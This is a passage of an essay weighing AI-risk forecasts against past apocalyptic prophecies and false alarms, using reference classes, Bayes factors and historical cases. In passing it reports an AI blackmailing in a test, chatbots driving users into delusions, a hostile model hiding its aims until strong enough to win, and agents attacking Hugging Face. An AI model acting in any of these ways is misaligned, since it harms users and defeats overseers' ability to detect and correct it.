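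S.K. may be right about how a hostile model would behave, but then years of good behaviour would hardly count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares do count bad behaviour in its favour, listing six kinds of case that include blackmail in a test and users whom chatbots drove into delusions. Xhosa believers could likewise explain every failed date as long as anyone still kept cattle. The comparison holds here, though a theory can be hard to test and still be true. A spy also behaves well until he has something to gain, so catching one requires other evidence. For an AI system, that means studying what happens inside the model as well as what it writes.

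Mechanize sells practice environments for AI agents, so it would lose business if governments acted on the warnings. Its point about the biscuits is still good.

### A year for a title

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years. In it, AI takes over programming in early 2027 and then speeds up AI research until machines far surpass people. In one of the story's two endings, the machines exterminate humanity.

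The 2027 in the title was roughly the authors' most likely single year for the crucial advances, though many readers took it as a predicted date for the end of the world. The authors' median dates, by which each thought the chance had reached 50%, ranged from 2028 to 2032. Someone might, for example, give those advances a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029. The most likely year is then 2027, but the total passes 50% only in 2029.

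The story's writers also didn't believe its details. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that they had to give the AI in the story a particular goal, but thought that goal had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Millerites who left their potatoes in the ground must have been far more confident in their reading of the Book of Daniel.

Several newspapers later reported that the group had delayed its forecast, but they had compared its old most likely year with its new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group corrected them but admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. Anyone who puts a year in a title should also expect readers to take it as the predicted date.

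Harold Camping's followers moved their dates only after each one had passed, so their revisions were excuses. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, revised one of his AI forecasts before its date arrived. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The new date is easier to prove wrong because it comes sooner.

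The group also publishes its working. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast. He thinks the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that companies could do without human programmers at about 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months

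or until about May 2028. Anyone can dispute these numbers. METR, the testing organisation, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in one study, though it suspected that the true figure was higher. Starting from 1.04, the same sum gives the spring of 2030. Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about four times, which would bring the date forward to the autumn of 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that two other methods, based on company revenue and on how long a task AI can complete, gave almost the same date. But he chose the inputs to all three, much as Miller chose the starting points of his three prophetic periods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. According to the update, its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards what they already believed.

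They have also made their forecasts harder to prove wrong. From now on, the dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. That is a sensible thing to forecast when people are asking for a slowdown, but OpenAI has already paused training twice in 2026, and a forecaster who misses could blame such pauses. Still, it is better to announce the condition in advance than to add it after the forecast fails, as Camping's followers did when they brought up time zones.

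### What the forecasters got right

The predictions about AI's abilities have done well so far. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. By August 2026 the group's estimate was 70–90%. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied the story in 2025, found it far-fetched and expected slower progress. A year later they thought many of its specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality and were revising their own forecasts (FutureSearch, 2026).

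The group's worst mistake was expecting the public to care about AI sooner than it did, at least according to the survey the group had chosen as its measure. The group also expected that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects, and the leading American company would have much better security than any company yet has.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted human-level AI by 2027, has a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight main predictions as on track, four as undecided and one as clearly wrong. Aschenbrenner had expected open-source models, which anyone can download, to fade away.

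The AI Futures Project graded its own work, so its figures deserve some caution, but FutureSearch had no such reason to be generous. This record is much better than the one the student essay describes, so people who say that AI will soon be very powerful are harder to dismiss. It doesn't show that powerful AI will turn on people, which is the part of the story that most resembles religion and which no forecast about programming or revenue can test.

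### Prayer and engineering

Like the atomic scientists, people who work on AI safety hold an avertive belief, meaning a belief that disaster threatens but can be prevented. In *Avertive Apocalypticism*, the folklorist Daniel Wojcik (2011) writes mainly about religious groups that hope to prevent destruction by prayer or ritual. The Aetherius Society, whose founder said that beings in space had contacted him, claims to store its members' prayers in "Spiritual Energy Batteries" and to have ended the Cold War with them. But Wojcik also includes books that urged readers to act by ordinary means, such as Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, on pesticides, and Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*. Carson was largely right, but most of the famines Ehrlich predicted never happened.

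The category fits engineers and lobbyists much better than it fits people awaiting rescue. Thelot writes that both religion and the fear of AI treat the cataclysm as "not only inevitable but necessary" for paradise. This is true of the Book of Revelation but wrong about Amodei, who calls the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling, and about Bengio, who asked the UN for controls, presumably because he thinks they could help. Moravec and Kurzweil did think a great change was inevitable, but they looked forward to it.

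Some of the hope does resemble that of apocalyptic religion, though. *Why Study Millennialism Today?* uses the term "avertive millennialism" for the belief that collective salvation will follow once people avert the disaster. Amodei comes close to this belief when he writes that there is "a hugely better world on the other side" of the danger.

Wojcik's best example also shows how people can misuse an avertive belief. In the 1980s Elizabeth Clare Prophet, the leader of the Church Universal and Triumphant, told her followers to gather in Montana, where they built fallout shelters. She thought a Soviet attack was likely around certain dates, including 15 March 1990. That night members went down into the shelters, and some prayed until morning. No attack came then or on the next date, in April, and at least half of the three or four thousand people who had moved to Montana left. The following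 year Prophet told her church that its prayers and preparations had prevented a nuclear war.

This is the prevention paradox used as an excuse, and AI researchers could use it too. If powerful AI arrives and does no harm, they could say their work made it safe. But they can test some of that work before the outcome is known. For example, an engineer can stage a break-out from a closed test environment and see whether the monitoring system catches it, whereas nobody could test in advance whether Prophet's prayers would stop a nuclear attack. Still, engineers can't yet run that test on a system far more capable than today's.

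### Who is saved, and who may disagree

Camping expected God to take the saved to heaven and leave everyone else to suffer, and the Anabaptists of Münster drove out people who refused baptism. Believing that AI is dangerous, by contrast, doesn't make a person more likely than anyone else to survive it. If AI killed everyone, the people who had warned about it would die too, and if researchers learned to control it, people who had laughed at the warnings would be just as safe.

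Thelot reasonably answers that the benefits may go to a few. Longer or digital lives may be available only to people who can pay, and today's systems already treat some groups worse than others, for instance when they misidentify black people's faces. This is a serious objection to how companies might sell AI, but it concerns money and ownership more than faith, and it would apply to any expensive medicine. AI's builders come closer to thinking of themselves as chosen. Bengio observed that each American company claims that it alone would use the technology morally.

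Religious groups argue among themselves, as Miller's followers did over Samuel Snow's date, but they seldom keep members who reject the main prediction. People who work on AI disagree about nearly everything. Mechanize thinks the danger from AI is small enough to justify automating the whole economy. Anthropic predicted that extraordinarily capable AI would exist by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher expected the company to be proved clearly wrong by the middle of that year. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model but give different dates.

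AI experts disagree about how great the danger is. That disagreement is a healthy sign, but it means outsiders can't simply trust an expert consensus, as they can on the climate.

### Habits that do resemble religion

Some people who fear AI see only two possible futures. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers will get only one try. They can correct an AI while it is weak, but their methods must already work once it is strong enough to kill everyone. Mechanize doubts that the division between weak and deadly AI is so sharp. It points out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and argues that AI systems will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and fix faults. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if you were raising dragons to be your slaves, it wouldn't matter how slowly they grew up.

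Which side is right depends on whether weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, and nobody knows yet. Meanwhile, people who expect either extinction or paradise may not plan for dangers Amodei lists, such as mass unemployment and governments that use AI to seize power. They may also accept almost any measure that promises to avoid extinction.

Alarm can also win people a following. Few people left their crops in the ground when Miller said "about 1843", but many more did after Snow named a day. Amodei thinks something similar happened in 2023 and 2024, when "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. He gives no figures for this impression, but it is plausible because someone who is sure of disaster attracts more attention than someone who puts the chance at 5%.

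A movement that believes everything is at stake can easily ask its members for sacrifices. Xhosa believers called a man selfish if he spared his cattle, and a researcher might come to feel the same about a colleague who keeps a well-paid job at an AI company. But a sacrifice shows only that a person is sincere, not that the belief is true. Jacob Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said about superintelligence, as the Millerites' unharvested potatoes were good evidence that they expected Christ to return in October 1844.

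Amodei warned against these habits in his January essay. He asked people to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both believing that doom is inevitable and "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He argued that people who used the language of religion or science fiction had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and had contributed to the backlash that followed. In a footnote, he added that prophecies of salvation are unhelpful for basically the same reasons as prophecies of doom.

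The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected strongly in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accusing Amodei of trying to look like the sensible middle while "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". Mowshowitz has a point, since calling an argument quasi-religious doesn't answer it, and a plain statement of a strange danger will always sound a little like science fiction. Amodei also runs a company that would suffer from the extreme actions he dislikes. But he does answer the argument for inevitable doom elsewhere in his essay, and anyone can check his complaint about evidence against what a campaigner has published.

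This also applies to Amodei. In January he wrote that much stronger action might become necessary, but only with better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than anyone had at the time. In September he called for an immediate slowdown, citing the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who doubts that the attack was sufficient evidence can examine what OpenAI's agents did and dispute his conclusion.

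## What past false alarms imply about a new warning

How much past false alarms should discredit a new warning depends almost entirely on which past warnings one counts. William Miller, Harold Camping and Gary North all thought the world they knew was about to end, and all were wrong. Someone who generalizes from them might conclude that people who think AI makes this century decisive are probably wrong too. This argument is attractive because it requires no knowledge of AI.

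### MacAskill's long odds

In 2020, MacAskill argued that we probably don't live at the hinge of history. He started with how unlikely any given person is to be among the most influential, and didn't rely on failed prophecies. If all you know about yourself is that you live in Scotland, the chance that you are one of its 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million. He applies the same reasoning to everyone who will ever live. If people settle 0.1% of the stars in the galaxy, there could be a trillion trillion people to come, and the chance that you are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

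Only extraordinarily strong evidence can overcome odds like these. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Raising a claim's probability from one in 100 million to about one in ten takes a factor of 10 million. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. MacAskill doubted that informal arguments about AI could provide a factor in the millions.

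He also thought the conclusion itself was suspicious. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is very improbable, and most orders raise no suspicion. But if the cards are in perfect order, you suspect that nobody shuffled them, because an unshuffled pack is likely to be in that order. Someone who concludes that they live at the most important moment ever should likewise suspect a mistake, because people find present events more vivid than future ones and look for arguments that support their own cause.

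His other argument extends a past trend. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural. MacAskill thinks that if that person had wanted to help the distant future, they would have done better to pass their money on to us, because we know far more about science and ethics. The same is true, less clearly, of someone in 1920 or 1970. If people can do more good as knowledge grows, and knowledge keeps growing, then the most influential people are probably yet to be born.

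The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that this addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit called our period dangerous because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity does survive and fills the galaxy, so anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction.

Allowing for a short future shortens the odds enormously. Let N be the number of people still to be counted, in millions. The chance of being in the most influential million is the average of 1/N over all the possible futures, and the futures with few people dominate that average. If there is a 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last generation, that possibility alone contributes

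0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1 in 77,000

which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

The mathematics is right, but it helps believers less than it seems to. The contribution comes from futures in which almost nobody follows us, where being among the most influential people left is no great distinction. MacAskill had also partly answered the objection in a note added to *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* in March 2020. People who think that wise action now would probably secure a vast future must give a fair chance to this century being decisive and a vast future following it. The long odds still apply to that combination.

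Mogensen raises a stronger objection to the inductive argument. MacAskill wants to know whether to spend money now or invest it, so he needs to compare the two. If investing has become more effective as fast as spending has, the rising effectiveness of spending gives no reason to wait. It is also unclear which actions count as spending and which as investment. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, but he seems to count shaping a society's values in 1600 as spending.

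MacAskill himself offered a better reason to start from a higher probability. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast can therefore last for only a brief part of history, and people are most likely to discover a decisive technology while they are inventing quickly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls within a fast-growing period of 10,000 years that includes our own. The chance then averages 0.1% per century, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 would raise that to about 9%.

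He has since moved much further. He told 80,000 Hours that since 2017 he had been informally comparing two ways of forecasting: extending broad trends while distrusting any claim that the present is special, and reasoning from how a particular thing works. He thought the second had done better on Covid, solar power and AI. He wished he had tested this more formally, and without a written record it is hard to know how many failures he has forgotten. His other reason, which is easier to check, is that AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once, so the years when that happens are unusual. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and a co-author argue that AI could then bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

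### A hundred years of predicted collapse

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industry and society, argues from history instead. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), he traces popular fear of technological doom to the end of the First World War. Some Victorian intellectuals had worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. After 1918 people feared new weapons in general, and later nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and AI.

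In his account, these fears develop similarly. Someone argues, usually correctly, that something would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Then people predict, with much weaker support, that this will happen within a decade or two, and journalists and film-makers drop the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years and loses interest. The weak step is going from "possible" to "soon", and he thinks people who fear AI make it too, by feeding guesses into elaborate models.

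That step is worth checking in any forecast. People have begun to check it for AI, and forecasts of what AI would be able to do by now have held up fairly well. Landau-Taylor also concedes that people should judge each warning on its technical merits, and that humanity is surely closer to being able to destroy itself than it was in 1918. His history is therefore a reason to ask for a complete argument, but it can't show that a particular argument is incomplete.

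A blunter version of the argument compares AI with a messiah. Prophets have often announced that a godlike being is coming, perhaps soon, and that people will live in heaven on earth if they prepare and perish if they don't. So far they have all been wrong. The usual reply is that other warnings sounded just as wild and came true. A physicist who warned in 1942 that atomic weapons were coming and might end humanity would have sounded much like a prophet. So would an Aztec scout who warned in 1519 that a few hundred strangers in giant boats could bring down the empire.

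The physicist would have been right about the weapons but, so far, wrong about the end of humanity. The reply shows that a warning can sound absurd and still be largely true, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because people choose these examples knowing how they ended.

### Two ways of counting

A simple calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on the reference class, the set of past cases grouped with the new warning. The figures are invented for illustration, because nobody has compiled a full list of either kind of warning.

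Suppose that 200 people or groups have named a date for the end of the world and none was right. Suppose also that scientists have given eight warnings of grave danger based on technical arguments, and that two of those dangers were real. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance that the next case will be a hit:

(hits + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

The rule adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, so the estimated chance of a hit never falls to zero, even after a run of misses. This chance is the base rate, the estimate before considering any evidence about AI itself. If that evidence is 20 times more likely when the warning is true than when it is false, we update the estimate by converting the base rate to odds and multiplying by 20.

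| | Dated prophecies | Technical warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 200 | 8 |
| Hits | 0 | 2 |
| Chance by Laplace's rule | 1/202 ≈ 0.5% | 3/10 = 30% |
| As odds | 1 to 201 | 3 to 7 |
| Odds after multiplying by 20 | 20 to 201 | 60 to 7 |
| Final chance | 20/221 ≈ 9% | 60/67 ≈ 90% |

Two people could therefore agree on all the facts about AI and still reach estimates of 9% and 90%, only because they grouped it with different cases.

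The higher figure is easy to misuse. Anyone who classes AI as a technical warning because its critics offer technical arguments would count those arguments twice by including them in the factor of 20. A hit in that column also means only that the danger was real and grave, not that everyone died or that the era settled the long-run future, so the 90% isn't a chance of extinction. And there are only eight cases. If one of the two hits were really a miss, Laplace's rule would give 20% instead of 30%.

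*On AI Doom*, a 2026 online essay, looks for past cases that really resemble AI. It considers genetic engineering in the 1970s, the Y2K bug, the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole, and climate change. Most experts never thought that any of these would wipe out humanity. The essay finds that nuclear war is the only other danger that has made experts fear for human survival over many years. One comparable case, whose outcome is still open, is not enough to establish a base rate.

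### Bombers, famine and metals

Counting the warnings that came true also requires knowing what happened after each one. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. British planners later expected bombing to kill about 600,000 people in the first sixty days. Bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war, partly because radar and fast fighters made possible a defence that few people had foreseen in 1932.

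Landau-Taylor estimates that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft caused less than a tenth of the war's deaths, and that the war killed about the same share of Europeans as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Baldwin was clearly wrong about that war, but his warning was too early as well as exaggerated. Bombers did burn Hamburg and Tokyo, and by the late 1950s the superpowers had enough hydrogen bombs to do to Europe roughly what he had feared.

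In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. That decade had terrible famines, including one in Bangladesh, but none on that scale. The world's population has more than doubled since, and food per person has increased. Plant breeders deserve some of the credit, because their new wheat was already raising India's harvests when the book came out. Governments and foundations had funded their work partly because they feared famine, so action prevented some of the hunger. But Ehrlich had written that it was too late to prevent a large rise in the world's death rate, and the rate fell.

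*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is harder to judge because it used a computer model in which growth ended in collapse before 2100, mainly because resources ran short, and that date is still far off. The metal shortages that many readers expected within a few decades didn't happen, because companies found new deposits and substitutes. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper in ten years, after adjusting for inflation, and all five were. Simon was right about how markets respond to scarcity, but he was also lucky with the decade. Later calculations suggest that Ehrlich would have won over most ten-year periods in the twentieth century.

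### Ozone

Landau-Taylor lists pollution among the predicted disasters that never happened, and writes that "the normal operation of industry was perfectly able to solve these problems". His examples include smog, acid rain and chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. He also says that most wealthy countries made companies clean up.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and measurements from research aircraft soon showed that chlorine was responsible. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Scientists later modelled a world without the treaty and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been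 gone by 2065.

People prevented the forecast disaster because they believed the forecast. The prevention paradox is weaker here than usual, because scientists measured the damage before anyone repaired it. Such a warning should count as correct, and anyone who counts it as a false alarm will underestimate the next one.

### Nuclear winter

In 1983 scientists warned that burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. There it would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. Landau-Taylor thinks their models have held up badly. Smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War stayed low, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared sooner than the models predicted. But the Canadian fires also supported part of the theory, which depends on soot absorbing sunlight, heating the air around it and rising with that air. Schiff's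 *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite data showing that soot from the fires rose high into the stratosphere in this way.

Congress asked for a full review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee found large uncertainties at every step, from how much of a city would burn to how badly crops would fail. Many earlier studies had assumed a war with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than today's arsenals would allow. The largest war the committee proposed for future studies involves 2,000 warheads.

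The main dispute is whether a nuclear war would send large amounts of soot into the upper atmosphere. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that studies disagree on this, but that most predict substantial global cooling if it happened. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe effects, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally don't. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

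Newer research gives little reason to relax. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) describes modelling presented in May 2026, which found that such a war could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia, and cool the planet for several years. According to the summary of CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, explosions might kill hundreds of millions of people. Famine and the breakdown of society might kill ten times as many, but those deaths are much harder to predict.

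Landau-Taylor is therefore right that experts don't agree that nuclear war would end civilisation, but wrong to treat the theory as another failed prophecy. The theory predicts what would happen after a nuclear war. Four decades without one can't show whether it is true, so it should count as neither a correct prediction nor a failed one.

### What survivors cannot observe

Even a complete and fair list of past warnings would have one gap, because nobody survives an extinction to record it.

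If technology had a 1% chance each year of killing everyone on each of 1,000 planets, people would still be alive on about 450 of them after 80 years, since 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45. Historians on those 450 planets would find that every past warning of extinction had been a false alarm. Historians on planets where technology carried no such risk would find the same, so neither group could tell from the record alone which kind of planet they lived on.

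The survivors may learn something from being alive. About 1,450 planets are still inhabited, and 1,000 of them are safe. Someone who reasons as if they were on a randomly chosen inhabited planet would put the chance of safety at 69%, up from 50% at the start. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a sound way to reason. Even if it is, 80 years without extinction raises the estimate only modestly.

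A clean record is much better evidence about lesser catastrophes, because they leave survivors to record them. Suppose the technologies people feared had a 5% chance each year of causing a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity. The chance of getting through 80 years without one would be 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7%. No such disaster happened in those years, so the risk was very probably below 5% a year. If it was 1% a year, the chance would be 45%, so rarer disasters remain quite possible.

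This also gives some indirect evidence about extinction. A disease or a war that could kill everyone would usually have milder versions that killed many people first, so a shortage of those is reassuring. It is less reassuring about AI if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a hostile system would behave well until it was strong enough to win. For some natural dangers, scientists can use independent records. Astronomers can count asteroids and the craters they have left on the Moon, and MacAskill puts the natural risk from a collision at about one in 100 million a year. There is no such record for AI.

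### Acting on a small chance

Someone who ends up at 9%, or even 0.5%, still has to decide what to do. On the simplest reckoning, a precaution is worth buying if

chance of the disaster × loss the precaution would prevent > cost of the precaution

In 2019 the United States had 12 million usable N95 masks in stock and would have needed about 3.5 billion in a serious respiratory outbreak. *On AI Doom* puts the cost of the missing masks at perhaps $2 billion. If those masks would have prevented $200 billion of losses in a pandemic, they were worth buying as long as the chance of one before they expired was above 1%, so an official could have thought a pandemic very unlikely and still had good reason to buy them. Hospitals could also have used some of the masks in ordinary years.

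The same formula can seem to justify almost any action that has a tiny chance of preventing a large enough loss, such as the loss of the whole human future. In 2019 MacAskill thought it plausible that even a 0.1% chance of living at the hinge of history would justify investing significant resources in what would be best if it were true. But a year later he wrote that nobody has a good theory of how to evaluate tiny probabilities of enormous value.

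Making an irreversible sacrifice to avert an unlikely disaster also has practical problems. The sacrifice may not work, and people who understand a danger poorly may easily make it worse. The same reasoning would justify equally large sacrifices for other unlikely disasters, but a family can give away its farm only once. If it does so now, it can't respond to better evidence later. Waiting is also risky if the danger could arrive before the evidence does. A drastic step may then be right, but only if there are good grounds for thinking both that the danger is likely and that the step would help.

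American officials faced this choice in 1976, after a soldier in New Jersey died of a new swine flu. Some experts preferred to make the vaccine and store it until the virus spread. That would have delayed vaccination by some weeks if an epidemic had begun, but it would have let officials decide later whether to vaccinate. Officials instead decided to vaccinate the whole country. They vaccinated about 45 million people before stopping the programme. No epidemic came, and several hundred people developed a paralysing illness linked to the vaccine.

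Fear of overpopulation led to far greater harm. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government sterilised about eight million people, many of whom agreed only because officials threatened their pay, housing or rations. India's harvests kept growing faster than its population, but most of the sterilisations were permanent.
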